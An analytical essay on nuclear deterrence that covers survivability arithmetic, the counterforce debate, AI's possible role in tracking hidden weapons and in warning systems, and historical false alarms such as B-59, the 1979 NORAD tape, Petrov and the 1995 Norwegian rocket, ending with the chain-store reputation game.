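This led Schelling to some odd recommendations. A government might do well to reduce its own ability to launch a surprise attack, as long as its rival could see the change, or to pay for improvements to the rival's alarm system. He compared the two governments to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

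He also called a weapon that can kill people but cannot hit the other side's missiles "profoundly defensive", because it gives its owner no reason to strike first.

### What survives an attack

Suppose a country has 400 missiles in hardened silos, about as many as the United States has. An attacker aims two warheads at each silo, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying it. A silo survives only if both warheads fail. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, so about 16 of the 400 missiles remain. The attacker has used 800 warheads, more than half of what New START allowed each side to deploy.

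Sixteen missiles could still destroy sixteen cities. If the attacker has an independent 96 percent chance of destroying each of the 400 silos, the chance of destroying them all is 0.96⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 12 million. To have an even chance of destroying them all with two warheads per silo, the attacker would need each warhead to succeed about 96 percent of the time. In practice the failures would be partly linked, since one undetected guidance error could spare hundreds of silos at once. No country has ever fired 800 warheads at another, so the attacker would discover such errors during the war.

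Still, few governments would want their safety to depend on 16 missiles that might be cut off from their leaders, and submarines at sea provide most of the ability to retaliate. An American missile submarine carries about 20 missiles, most with several warheads, so one submarine that survives the attack could deliver more warheads than all 16 surviving silos.

Suppose ten such boats are at sea, and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of sinking each. If these chances are independent, it sinks all ten only 35 percent of the time, and the break-even prize for a first strike is about 1,900. If the chance for each boat is 50 percent, it sinks all ten about once in a thousand attempts, and the break-even prize is around a million. The assumption of independence is the weak point, because a new method that finds one submarine might find all of them.

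Russia, China and North Korea also put missiles on trucks, which leave their garrisons in a crisis. In the half hour an intercontinental missile takes to arrive, a truck moving at 40 kilometers an hour can get up to 20 kilometers from its last known position. If a warhead destroys launchers up to 3 kilometers away, covering the whole area within that distance takes at least 45 warheads, though roads and terrain may narrow the search. An attacker that could follow the truck continuously and redirect a missile in flight would need only one warhead. Bombers get similar protection by dispersing to many airfields or being in the air when the attack arrives.

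None of these weapons can retaliate without an order. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), a study of weapons that travel part of the way around the Earth in orbit before coming down, describes how little time American leaders would have. Satellites need about a minute to detect the missile's hot exhaust, and the warning centers need about four to report how confident they are. In the short time left, the president must move to safety, decide on a response, or do both.

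Launching the silo missiles before the attack lands would save 400 of them instead of 16, but the president would have to rely entirely on sensors. Submarines make it unnecessary to launch that quickly. A British prime minister writes a letter to each submarine commander with instructions in case the government no longer exists, and the commander can take weeks to confirm that it is gone.

Others would rather automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union partly did with Perimeter. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 argument for an American automated response system based on AI. A fault in such a system could start a nuclear war.

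### Wohlstetter's warning

In the 1950s many people assumed that two countries with nuclear weapons would automatically deter each other. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic weapons, compared the two superpowers to scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 missiles and the United States had ten old bombers with ten hydrogen bombs, only a madman would attack.

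Albert Wohlstetter, also at RAND, replied in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that Rovere was assuming the ten bombs would reach their targets. He calculated that even if the bombers were in extremely strong shelters at ten separate bases, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. Any planes already in the air would have to get past alert air defenses. He listed six hurdles a weapon has to clear to strike back.

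| What the weapon must do | Where Wohlstetter expected trouble |
|---|---|
| Operate safely and affordably for years in peacetime | Missiles on road convoys and large numbers of armed bombers in the air, because of accidents and cost |
| Survive the attack | Bombers on the ground, especially against missiles fired from the sea |
| Receive a decision to retaliate | Submarines and other mobile weapons, because an enemy could jam signals or destroy communication centers |
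| Reach enemy territory | Bombers that depend on tankers or foreign bases |
| Get through the defenses | Small missiles, which carry few decoys |
| Destroy the target | Small or inaccurate warheads, if the enemy has good shelters |

A weapon with an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the six hurdles has only about a 26 percent chance of clearing them all. The attacker can also study the hurdles beforehand and concentrate its effort where the defender is weakest.

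Wohlstetter also disputed the widespread belief that a third of American bombers were in the air and ready to fight at any moment. According to Senate hearings, the average was about 4 percent, including bombers that were not fully fueled and carried no bombs. Spreading the rest over more bases would provide only limited protection, because a Soviet missile costing perhaps 16 million dollars could destroy a bomber squadron costing half a billion. He thought the new Polaris submarines would survive an attack very well but might never receive the order to fire.

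His most unsettling argument was that Soviet leaders might see striking first as the smaller risk. Their country had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. They might expect to lose fewer than that in a nuclear war, and they might also think it dangerous not to attack, perhaps because they feared an American attack. In the break-even formula, *D* might be smaller than Western writers supposed, and the value of peace might be negative.

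The Soviet missile force of the early 1960s was much smaller than Wohlstetter had allowed for. By the time it caught up, the United States had put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, much as he had urged. It is therefore hard to know whether these precautions prevented an attack or whether the Soviet government never seriously considered one. His analysis still undermines explanations of the long peace based only on the number of bombs, because for part of that time the weapons' survival depended on expensive choices that governments could have made differently.

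Some of those choices conflict. A force that can destroy enemy missiles before launch may limit the damage if war comes, but *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, warned that it could also suggest an intention to strike first. The article recommended building such a force only alongside a very strong second-strike capability. That capability removes the owner's need to hurry, but not the rival's.

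### The dispute over counterforce

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that the security the superpowers eventually achieved is eroding. For decades a country could protect its weapons by hardening or hiding them. According to the abstract of a talk of the same title to the American Physical Society, accurate weapons have undercut hardening, and a revolution in remote sensing has undercut hiding.

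The effect of accuracy follows from a standard approximation for an attack on a silo. If *R* is the distance within which a warhead destroys it and *M* is the median miss distance, the kill chance is

$$1 - 0.5^{(R/M)^2}.$$

When *R* and *M* are equal, the kill chance is 50 percent, and two warheads per silo leave 100 of the 400 missiles intact. Halving the miss distance raises the kill chance to about 94 percent and leaves fewer than two intact. Adding concrete to the silos cannot easily offset this improvement. Reliability then becomes the attacker's main problem, because if one attacking missile in ten fails in flight, about ten silos survive instead of two.

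Lieber and Press think this helps explain why nuclear-armed states never stopped competing. If an arsenal were safe forever, its owner would have little reason to worry about a rival's improvements. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. By Ellsberg's reasoning, following this advice would lower its rivals' critical risk, so the advice makes sense mainly for someone who thinks the advantage in a war is worth a somewhat greater chance of war. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016), they had already predicted that it would become much harder to deter nuclear use during conventional wars, when a state that is losing may fear for its arsenal.

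Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas challenged the 2017 article in an exchange with Lieber and Press, which the same journal published as *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues, 2018). Optimists can accept every claim about accuracy and still reply that an attacker needs near-perfect results. Leaving two missiles instead of 100 is an impressive technical achievement, but two hydrogen bombs on two large cities would be among the worst disasters in history. A modest chance of that is enough to deter a leader from attacking for most of the gains they could want.

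Size and variety also protect an arsenal. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* says it is "extremely difficult to imagine" an attack that would destroy a large fraction of American forces, which are spread among hundreds of silos, bombers that can disperse, and submarines that patrol undetected. That judgment is about the United States and has little bearing on North Korea, which has far fewer weapons and no comparable submarine force. Lieber and Press's argument is most convincing for arsenals like North Korea's.

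Some hidden weapons have been easier to find than others. During the Cold War, the US Navy often tracked Soviet missile submarines with seabed microphones and its own attack submarines, so the Soviet submarines were less well hidden than the American ones. Mobile missiles on land proved harder to find in the Gulf War of 1991. American and allied aircraft searched for Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, but a survey that the US Air Force later commissioned could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Sensors have improved enormously since then, but the owners of mobile missiles have also had time to improve their decoys, tunnels and routines for moving.

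### AI and the search for hidden weapons

AI could tip this contest by combining many weak signals that human analysts could never compare in time. A satellite image, a radio signal and a soldier's phone might together reveal a truck's location, even if none of them would be enough alone. Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, says in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026) that this has already happened. He writes that AI, together with cyber operations, drones and sensors in space, can now track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles.

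Bracken's main illustration is an American car insurer whose phone app records how fast customers accelerate and can detect whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The analogy is reasonable for trucks whose crews carry phones but weak for submarines. The insurer's customers have agreed to carry a device that reports their position, whereas submarines are designed to emit as little as possible, and seawater blocks most of what they do emit. Bracken also writes that no technological advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find a way around it. If so, one side might be able to see the other's submarines only briefly, though that would still be long enough for a first strike.

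Three authors with ties to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, were more cautious about what AI had achieved. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, AI had not produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority as of November 2025. They took little comfort from this, because a government that found such a breakthrough would try to keep it secret. AI has also advanced quickly since then.

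They worry that AI could make searching for long-shot ideas much cheaper. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms for factoring large numbers, a problem that matters for breaking codes, for a few hundred dollars. A small team of human experts might spend a million dollars on one such idea. The same approach suits any problem where answers are easy to check, and their example is finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles. An attacker could afford thousands of failures to find one method that works. This is an argument about what AI may find, without evidence that anyone has found it.

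Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also consider future AI that exposes the location of warheads, missiles and submarines. They expect threatened states to respond by keeping their weapons on hair-trigger alert. A government that believes its rival can track its submarines has the same reason to hurry even if it is wrong, and it may find it very difficult to confirm that they are still hidden.

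Cyber attacks make the third of Wohlstetter's hurdles harder to clear. They might prevent retaliation without damaging any missiles, and because all the weapons depend on orders from the same few people, one successful attack could stop the whole force. If an attacker had an even chance of doing this, its break-even prize would be 1,020 instead of practically infinite, even if it had no chance of finding a submarine.

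Generous and colleagues list new methods of disrupting command and control among the threats that governments and laboratories are now studying, but that does not show the methods work. An attacker would also have trouble knowing whether its intrusion had worked, since the only full test is a war. British submarines would be hard to stop from retaliating this way because they carry sealed letters of instruction. But a defender that discovered the intrusion might take it for the start of a nuclear attack.

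Conventional weapons can threaten nuclear forces too. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting could strike nuclear-related sites and provoke a nuclear response. He says India launched such an attack during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he does not make clear what India hit or whether AI was involved. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

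Missile defense is more destabilizing when its owner can also strike first. A defense that stops four out of five warheads would let through 80 from a full salvo of 400, far too many for the defender to accept. If a first strike left only 16 of them, about three would get through. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), both superpowers recognized this danger when they signed the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States left the treaty in 2002, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a national missile defense, since named Golden Dome, that is meant to stop attacks from major powers as well as weaker ones. AI might help such a system tell warheads from decoys, a long-standing problem, but no defense has ever faced a large nuclear salvo.

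Arsenals change slowly, which makes these projections harder to dismiss. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, the next American missile boat, began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Generous and colleagues doubt that a government could patch such systems as fast as AI might find weaknesses in them. They favor preparing many different ways of striking back, including some that the United States has developed but chosen not to deploy, so that no single discovery could disable them all. They admit that this could set off a destabilizing arms race.

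## Near-misses and execution by mistake

A nuclear force that can survive any attack must also be kept from launching when no attack is coming. Deterrence does little to prevent a mistaken launch, because the people ordering it would think they were retaliating.

### Wars that nobody intends

The most familiar danger is a false alarm, in which warning crews mistake something harmless for incoming missiles. A weapon could also go off without a government order. In January 1961, an American bomber lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One landed largely intact, but five of its six safety devices had failed.

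A conventional war could spread to nuclear forces too. The political scientist Barry Posen warned in the 1980s that NATO ships hunting submarines in the Norwegian and Barents Seas might endanger the Soviet nuclear forces based nearby on the Kola Peninsula. Soviet leaders might then have felt they had to use those forces or lose them, even if NATO had not meant to attack those forces.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes 14 scenarios for how a nuclear war could begin and lists 60 incidents that might have led to one. The table groups the scenarios by how the war would start and counts the incidents in each group.

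| How the war would start | Scenarios | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate escalation of a war or crisis | 3 | 29 | Berlin, 1961, when Kennedy considered a first strike |
| Unintended escalation of a war or crisis | 3 | 5 | The submarine B-59, 1962 |
| An accidental, unauthorized or terrorist explosion that a state takes for an attack | 4 | 11 | Goldsboro, 1961 |
| A false alarm | 4 | 15 | The NORAD training tape, 1979 |

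Baum and colleagues point out that 11 of the 14 scenarios involve a mistake, which they think raises questions about how reliable deterrence is. But that proportion depends on how finely they divided the categories, and nearly half of the incidents belong to the three deliberate scenarios.

Not all 60 incidents on Baum and colleagues' list are near-misses. It includes the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and an attempt by the Islamic State to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. The list also has gaps. They found no accidents on foreign soil, but in 1966 an American bomber collided with its tanker over Palomares in Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell on and near the village. They expect their list to cover a larger share of American incidents than of other countries' incidents, because the United States is more open about its own.

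### Submarine B-59, October 1962

On October 1, 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Kola Peninsula for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On October 27, at the height of the missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting one of them, B-59. They dropped practice depth charges to make it surface, unaware that it had a nuclear weapon. The submarine's batteries were running out. Its officers had been unable to contact Moscow for two days, so they did not know whether a war had started.

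The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio intercept team. In Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Orlov recalls the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouting, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Savitsky then calmed down, consulted his political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decided to surface. Arms Control Wonk (2010) repeats a popular version in which the three men voted on whether to use the torpedo.

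The National Security Archive (2022), an American institute that publishes declassified documents, gives a different sequence of events. It relies on Arkhipov's only known public talk about them, in 1997, and on a 2012 interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. In this version, B-59 had already surfaced to charge its batteries. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 meters above the tower with searchlights on and fired more than 300 cannon shells. Savitsky, blinded, thought the war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway down. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signaling rather than attacking and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

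There is little evidence for either version. Ketov was not on board, and Arkhipov, who was, said nothing in his talk about his own role and avoided the subject of nuclear use. He offered only the hypothetical that if the captain had dived at once, nobody would have stopped to ask whether the planes were firing at the submarine or around it. The report that the four commanders drafted in December 1962 does not mention the incident. American deck logs confirm the depth charges and the surfacing, but Russia has not released its records of the mission.

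According to Peace News, Orlov and two other crew members agree that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still under water, which does not fit Ketov's story. Baum and colleagues report that the submarine's communications officer later said the crew never came close to launching it on purpose, and that sources conflict on whether they could have done so without Moscow's permission. The documents therefore support the claim that the captain was frightened and a colleague was calmer, but they do not establish that one man's vote prevented a nuclear war.

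### The NORAD training tape, November 1979

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, had a much better-documented scare on November 9, 1979. A technician mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer in operational use, and warning screens showed 1,400 incoming Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The operators had seen false warnings before, but *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that this one had the unmistakable pattern of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and missiles.

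It also did not look like a local fault, because other command centers were getting the same warning. According to a memo to President Jimmy Carter, which the National Security Archive has posted, the computers automatically passed such warnings to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. The displays were therefore all showing the same mistake.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, missile crews went on their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Within about six minutes, officers had checked the warning satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack, so they stood down. The tape had not affected the sensors. NORAD later changed its procedures so that nobody could run training tapes on the main system.

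The best-known story about the November 9 alarm probably comes from the one on June 3, 1980. Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, wrote that a military assistant, William Odom, woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) connects the call with November 9, but the tape ran in mid-morning, Washington time, and Odom is known to have listened in on a warning call during the night of June 3.

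In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski about an alarm on October 3, 1979, when a West Coast radar indicated with high confidence that a submarine had fired a missile toward the sea off Oregon. The duty officer should technically have brought Brzezinski and the defense secretary into an emergency call. A faulty computer chip caused another alarm on June 3, 1980. Three days later, the computers produced almost identical data, according to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). Officers contained that alarm at a lower level, but some bomber crews still started their engines.

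The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned Carter to be ready for another false alert but expected "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis. But Wright quotes Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, as saying that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

### Two alarms in Moscow, 1983 and 1995

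On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and by the usual account it then indicated four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that the alarm was false and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds at an unusual angle had caused the false alarm.

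The mistake came at a bad time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner and while the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was gravely ill. An American intelligence review, discussed in The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, raised doubts about whether Soviet leaders could have responded to a warning in time. If they could not, a hasty launch might have been less likely, or the decision might have fallen to someone of lower rank.

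The story comes largely from Petrov's own recollections, and Baum and colleagues cite a newspaper article based on an interview with him. He was an important barrier to a launch, but probably not the last one. Even if he had passed the alarm on, his superiors might still have waited for the ground radars, which would have shown nothing.

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar crews spotted a rocket off the Norwegian coast. It was flying like a submarine missile meant to explode high above Russia, which could blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Nuclear forces went on full alert. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the briefcase from which he could authorize a launch. Russian satellites detected no further launches, and the alarm ended. The rocket was carrying scientific instruments. Norway had told the Russian government about it in advance, but nobody had told the radar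 crews.

Baum and colleagues write that the incident "nearly saw Russia launch nuclear weapons". Their own summary of the facts does not support so strong a claim, and elsewhere in the paper they decline to judge how close any incident came. The most dramatic detail comes from Yeltsin, who was fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and may have welcomed a distraction. The case is still serious, because an ordinary failure to pass on a message apparently brought a false alarm to a president.

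### Turning alarms into a probability

Baum and colleagues express the yearly rate of nuclear war, λ, as

$$\lambda = \lambda_T P_T + \lambda_F P_F.$$

Here λ*T* is the yearly number of threatening events that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and *PT* is the chance that any one of them does. λ*F* is the yearly number of times a state falsely believes it is under nuclear attack, and *PF* is the chance that it then launches. A crisis can raise all four numbers, and if each of them doubles, the rate quadruples. Baum and colleagues do not put numbers into the formula because they think any estimate would involve too much guesswork.

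An earlier preprint by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) does estimate the false-alarm half of the sum, for the United States and Russia. They use a fault tree, an engineering diagram showing which combinations of failures lead to a disaster. At the first sign of attack, American officers hold a missile display conference. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the attack, they hold a threat assessment conference. If they have high confidence in the warning, they call a missile attack conference, which brings in the president. Barrett and colleagues assume the Russian system works in much the same way.

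| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alarms per country | 43 to 255 a year | American figures for 1977–1983 |
| Second-stage alarms per country | none or two a year | American figures for 1977–1983 |
| Chance that a US–Russian crisis begins | most likely 2 percent a year, at most 6 percent | one to three possible crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | the Cuban missile crisis |

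In those seven years the United States had 999 first-stage alarms. Six went on to the second stage and none to the third.

Barrett and colleagues estimate the chance of something that has never happened in *n* opportunities by first treating every probability as equally likely and then updating on the record, which gives an average estimate of 1/(*n* + 2). They know of only one alarm that reached the third stage, the Norwegian rocket, and Yeltsin did not launch. With *n* = 1, the estimated chance that a leader in that position would launch is one in three on average.

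A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose each country has two second-stage alarms a year, and none of its first 74, over 37 years, has gone further. By the formula, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 76. With four alarms a year between the two countries, and a leader who would launch in one third of the cases that go further, the risk is about 1.8 percent a year. If a leader would launch in only one such case in a hundred, the risk falls to about 0.05 percent. No historical record could settle which figure is closer to the truth.

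In a crisis, even a first-stage alarm can be dangerous if officers cannot explain it in time. If the time they need averages *y* minutes and they have *w* minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is

$$e^{-w/y}.$$

If *y* is two minutes, that chance is 0.7 percent with a ten-minute deadline and 37 percent with a two-minute deadline. A missile launched from a submarine close to the coast might leave no time.

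Barrett and colleagues modeled the risk of a mistaken launch and estimated a median probability of 0.9 percent a year, with a 90 percent range from 0.02 to 7 percent. The median falls to 0.3 percent if leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times. The top of the 90 percent range is 350 times the bottom, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for estimating the probability. Its alarm data are also old, because NORAD stopped releasing such figures in the mid-1980s.

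### Safeguards or luck

Sagan's 1993 book *The Limits of Safety* is the classic statement of the pessimistic reading. He argued that nuclear forces are so complicated, and their parts so closely connected, that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresees. Extra safeguards do not always help, because they add parts that can interact.

Two incidents listed by Baum and colleagues show that a precaution that resolves a false alarm could also cause one. In November 1961 American commanders lost contact with the missile-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, and feared an attack. The alert ended when a bomber keeping watch nearby confirmed that the radar was intact. In 1968 a bomber on the same kind of watch crashed near Thule with hydrogen bombs on board. If one had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and detected a nuclear blast there, as they would have in a Soviet attack.

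In *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, Toton and Scouras (2019) build on Sagan's work and conclude that deterrence could fail even if no single component failed. They cite an American bomber carrying thermonuclear weapons that took a wrong course over Alaska and flew about 1,300 miles before a ground station corrected it, within 300 miles of Soviet airspace. They present this as an incident of the Cuban missile crisis but date it to August 23, 1962, about two months before the crisis began. They admit that nobody has assessed how likely such incidents were to lead to war. The US Defense Department's own review of the crisis praised the military's "exemplary" competence.

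Pelopidas, who also took part in the counterforce dispute, puts more weight on luck. In a 2014 study for Chatham House, a British research institute, he and three colleagues argued that many incidents had come close to nuclear use. He has warned that officials who mistake luck for control will be too willing to run the same risks again. The French strategist Bruno Tertrais replied in 2017 that no incident since the Second World War had come close. He credits human prudence and effective safeguards, and thinks many stories of near-misses are exaggerated. The popular account of B-59 gives his view some support.

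The historian Francis Gavin shares Tertrais's dislike of alarmism but not his confidence about why there has never been a thermonuclear war. In *How Dangerous?*, Gavin (2020) writes that nobody really knows why. Historians have read millions of pages about the First World War and still disagree about its causes, and a war that did not happen is harder to explain.

Evidence about the barriers themselves could still narrow the dispute. A barrier is a safeguard if someone put it there for that purpose and it would probably work again with different people on duty. The independent sensors that ended the 1979 alarm meet this test, but a blocked stairway does not. Arkhipov meets it only in part, because he could have sailed on any of the four submarines.

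Petrov is harder to classify, because the Soviet military put an officer at that desk to exercise judgment. One could test whether he was a safeguard by showing the same data to a hundred trained officers who believed it was real. If 95 dismissed the alarm, the system was fairly sound at that point, but if only 50 did, the world was lucky. If governments have run such tests, they have kept the results secret.

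The American alarm figures are the nearest public substitute. Officers stopped 993 of 999 alarms at the first stage, which is good evidence that the first filter works. They also stopped all six that reached the second stage, but six cases are weak evidence that the second filter is reliable. Even if it failed 39 percent of the time, there would be a 5 percent chance of six successes in a row. Tertrais has good evidence about the early stages, where failures do the least harm, but neither side has much evidence about the last stages.

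### Always and never

Governments want their nuclear weapons always to fire on a valid order and never to fire otherwise. Strategists call this the always/never dilemma, because many measures that serve one aim weaken the other. Locks and codes make an unauthorized launch harder, but they give an attacker a chance to prevent retaliation by cutting communications. Delegating authority, or partly automating its transfer, as the Soviet Union did with Perimeter, makes retaliation harder to prevent but an unauthorized launch easier.

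A stricter warning rule reduces false alarms but misses more real attacks. Barrett and colleagues define *launch on warning* as a policy of acting on evidence from either satellites or radar, and *launch under attack* as a policy of waiting for evidence from both, which takes longer. Suppose each type of sensor independently misses 5 percent of real attacks and has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm during some period. If the government acts on either sensor, it misses 0.25 percent of attacks and has about a 2 percent chance of a false alarm. If it requires both, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.01 percent, but the government misses almost 10 percent of attacks.

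Barrett and colleagues assume that both countries use the stricter rule in calm times and the looser one in a crisis. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied these procedures, wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two were enough for high confidence. The protection against mistakes was therefore weakest in a crisis, when leaders were most likely to believe a false alarm. Intelligence would already suggest an attack, so one faulty sensor could be enough to produce high confidence. Officers might even have taken a sensor that stopped working as evidence that saboteurs had begun the war.

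Some measures reduce the danger of a mistake while preserving most of the ability to retaliate. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, each would have more time to check a warning. Barrett and colleagues estimate that this would cut the median risk from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year. The Russian arms specialist Pavel Podvig has proposed secretly taking missiles off alert part of the time, so that an attacker would not know when to strike. In Barrett and colleagues' model, doing this half the time in both countries reduces the risk to about 0.5 percent. The plan depends on secrecy, because a side that learned to detect the other's alert level would know when an attack had the best chance of succeeding.

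### AI in warning and command

AI could affect both sides of the dilemma, but armed forces seem to be introducing it into nuclear command slowly. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" in the Pentagon's plans for AI. The department is focusing its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though it also uses AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyber attacks.

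In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people must keep control of nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had publicly joined the United States in saying so. Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step but only modest progress. Neither government can inspect the other's software to check compliance.

The agreement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. In 1979 officers could check the warning on their screens against the sensors. If AI merged satellite, radar and intelligence data into a single assessment, an official might have nothing independent to compare it with. Developers would also have to train such a system largely on tests and simulations, because no country has suffered the kind of missile attack it would look for. But software that matched radar tracks against launch notices might have identified the Norwegian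 rocket within seconds.

Some governments want AI to forecast an attack before it begins. The Soviet Union had a similar aim with VRYAN, a 1979 computer program that used military, political and economic indicators to estimate the risk of an American first strike. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a strongly critical article from 2026, describes the American company Rhombus Power, which has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform to support strategic decisions. One of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, and 25,000 of them were correct. The company also says it helped calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use.

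A success rate of 78 percent is a poor guide to forecasts of something as rare as a nuclear attack. Suppose a system detected every real attack and gave a false alarm on only one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on any day were one in a million, about 999 of every 1,000 alarms would still be false.

The New Republic's main concern is "left of launch" operations, which aim to disable an enemy's missiles by sabotage, cyber attack or bombing before they take off. Here a false forecast would lead to a first strike on a country that had not been planning to attack, rather than to mistaken retaliation. A president could order that strike while keeping the human control that Biden and Xi agreed on.

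## Reputation and the norm against nuclear use

A defender that retaliates after its threat has failed gains nothing in that crisis, but it might gain in the next one if other governments conclude that it means what it says. Harry Truman justified American intervention in Korea this way, warning that a failure to respond would invite new aggression elsewhere. If the argument is sound, a threat to retaliate can be credible without doomsday machines or vengeful officers. Economists studying price wars worked out the conditions under which the argument holds.

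### The chain-store game

Selten (1978), in *The chain store paradox*, imagined a chain with branches in 20 towns. Each town has one potential rival, and the rivals decide in turn whether to open a shop. If one does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. The payoffs in each town are as follows.

| What happens in a town | Rival | Chain store |
|---|---|---|
| The rival stays out | 0 | 2 |
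| The rival opens, the store shares | ½ | 0 |
| The rival opens, the store fights | −½ | −1 |

Backward reasoning leads to the opposite of the common-sense strategy, which is to fight the first rival to scare off the other 19. In the last town, the store has nobody left to scare, so it shares the market. Fighting the 19th rival wouldn't change what happens in the 20th town, so the store has no reason to fight there either, and the 19th rival knows this. The same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first, so every rival opens a shop and the store never fights.

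Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept the game but made the rivals slightly unsure whether the store is "strong", meaning that it enjoys price wars and always fights. Suppose they see a one-in-ten chance that it is. A weak store now has a reason to imitate a strong one. If it shares a market even once, everyone knows it is weak and all later rivals open. Fighting loses it 1 but protects an income of 2 from every town where the rival then stays out.

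With these numbers, the first 17 rivals stay out, so the store never has to fight them. The 18th opens because a weak store by then has so little left to protect that it will fight only one time in three. Adding the chance that the store is strong, the rival faces a 40 percent risk of a price war, so opening is worth 0.6 × ½ − 0.4 × ½, or 0.1. If the store does fight, the chance that it is strong rises from one in ten to one in four (0.1/0.4), and the 19th rival hesitates. In the last town, a weak store shares the market whatever it did before.

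With one town, the rival would stay out only if it thought a price war was more than 50 percent likely. This is the deterrence inequality with equal gains and losses. Repetition lowers the threshold. With *n* towns left, the rival stays out if the chance that the store is strong exceeds (½)ⁿ, which is about 6 percent for four towns and 0.1 percent for ten.

*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) reached a similar result without assuming that any store enjoys fighting. Rivals merely suspect that the store might be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. A reputation is worth more when the store expects to use it more often and cares more about the future. As the rivals' suspicion shrinks toward zero, so does the chance that the store actually fights anyone, but fighting would still deter. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes that threats can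 stand for a long time without being carried out.

This result, though, depends on only one side having a reputation to protect. Kreps and Wilson also studied a store facing one persistent rival, where each suspects the other may never give in. Both may then fight round after round, each waiting for the other to quit, even if both are almost certain to lose money in the meantime. Kreps and Wilson compare this to the game of chicken. Two nuclear powers are more like this pair than like a store facing 20 easily deterred competitors.

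### When nobody is left to impress

All-out nuclear retaliation resembles the last town. The store fights because it expects to be in business tomorrow, but a government that has just fought a full nuclear war may have no later disputes to win. Suppose that retaliating costs *C*, that the reputation it earns would be worth *F*, and that the defender survives to use it with probability *s*. For reputation alone to justify retaliating, it must be true that

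$$sF > C.$$

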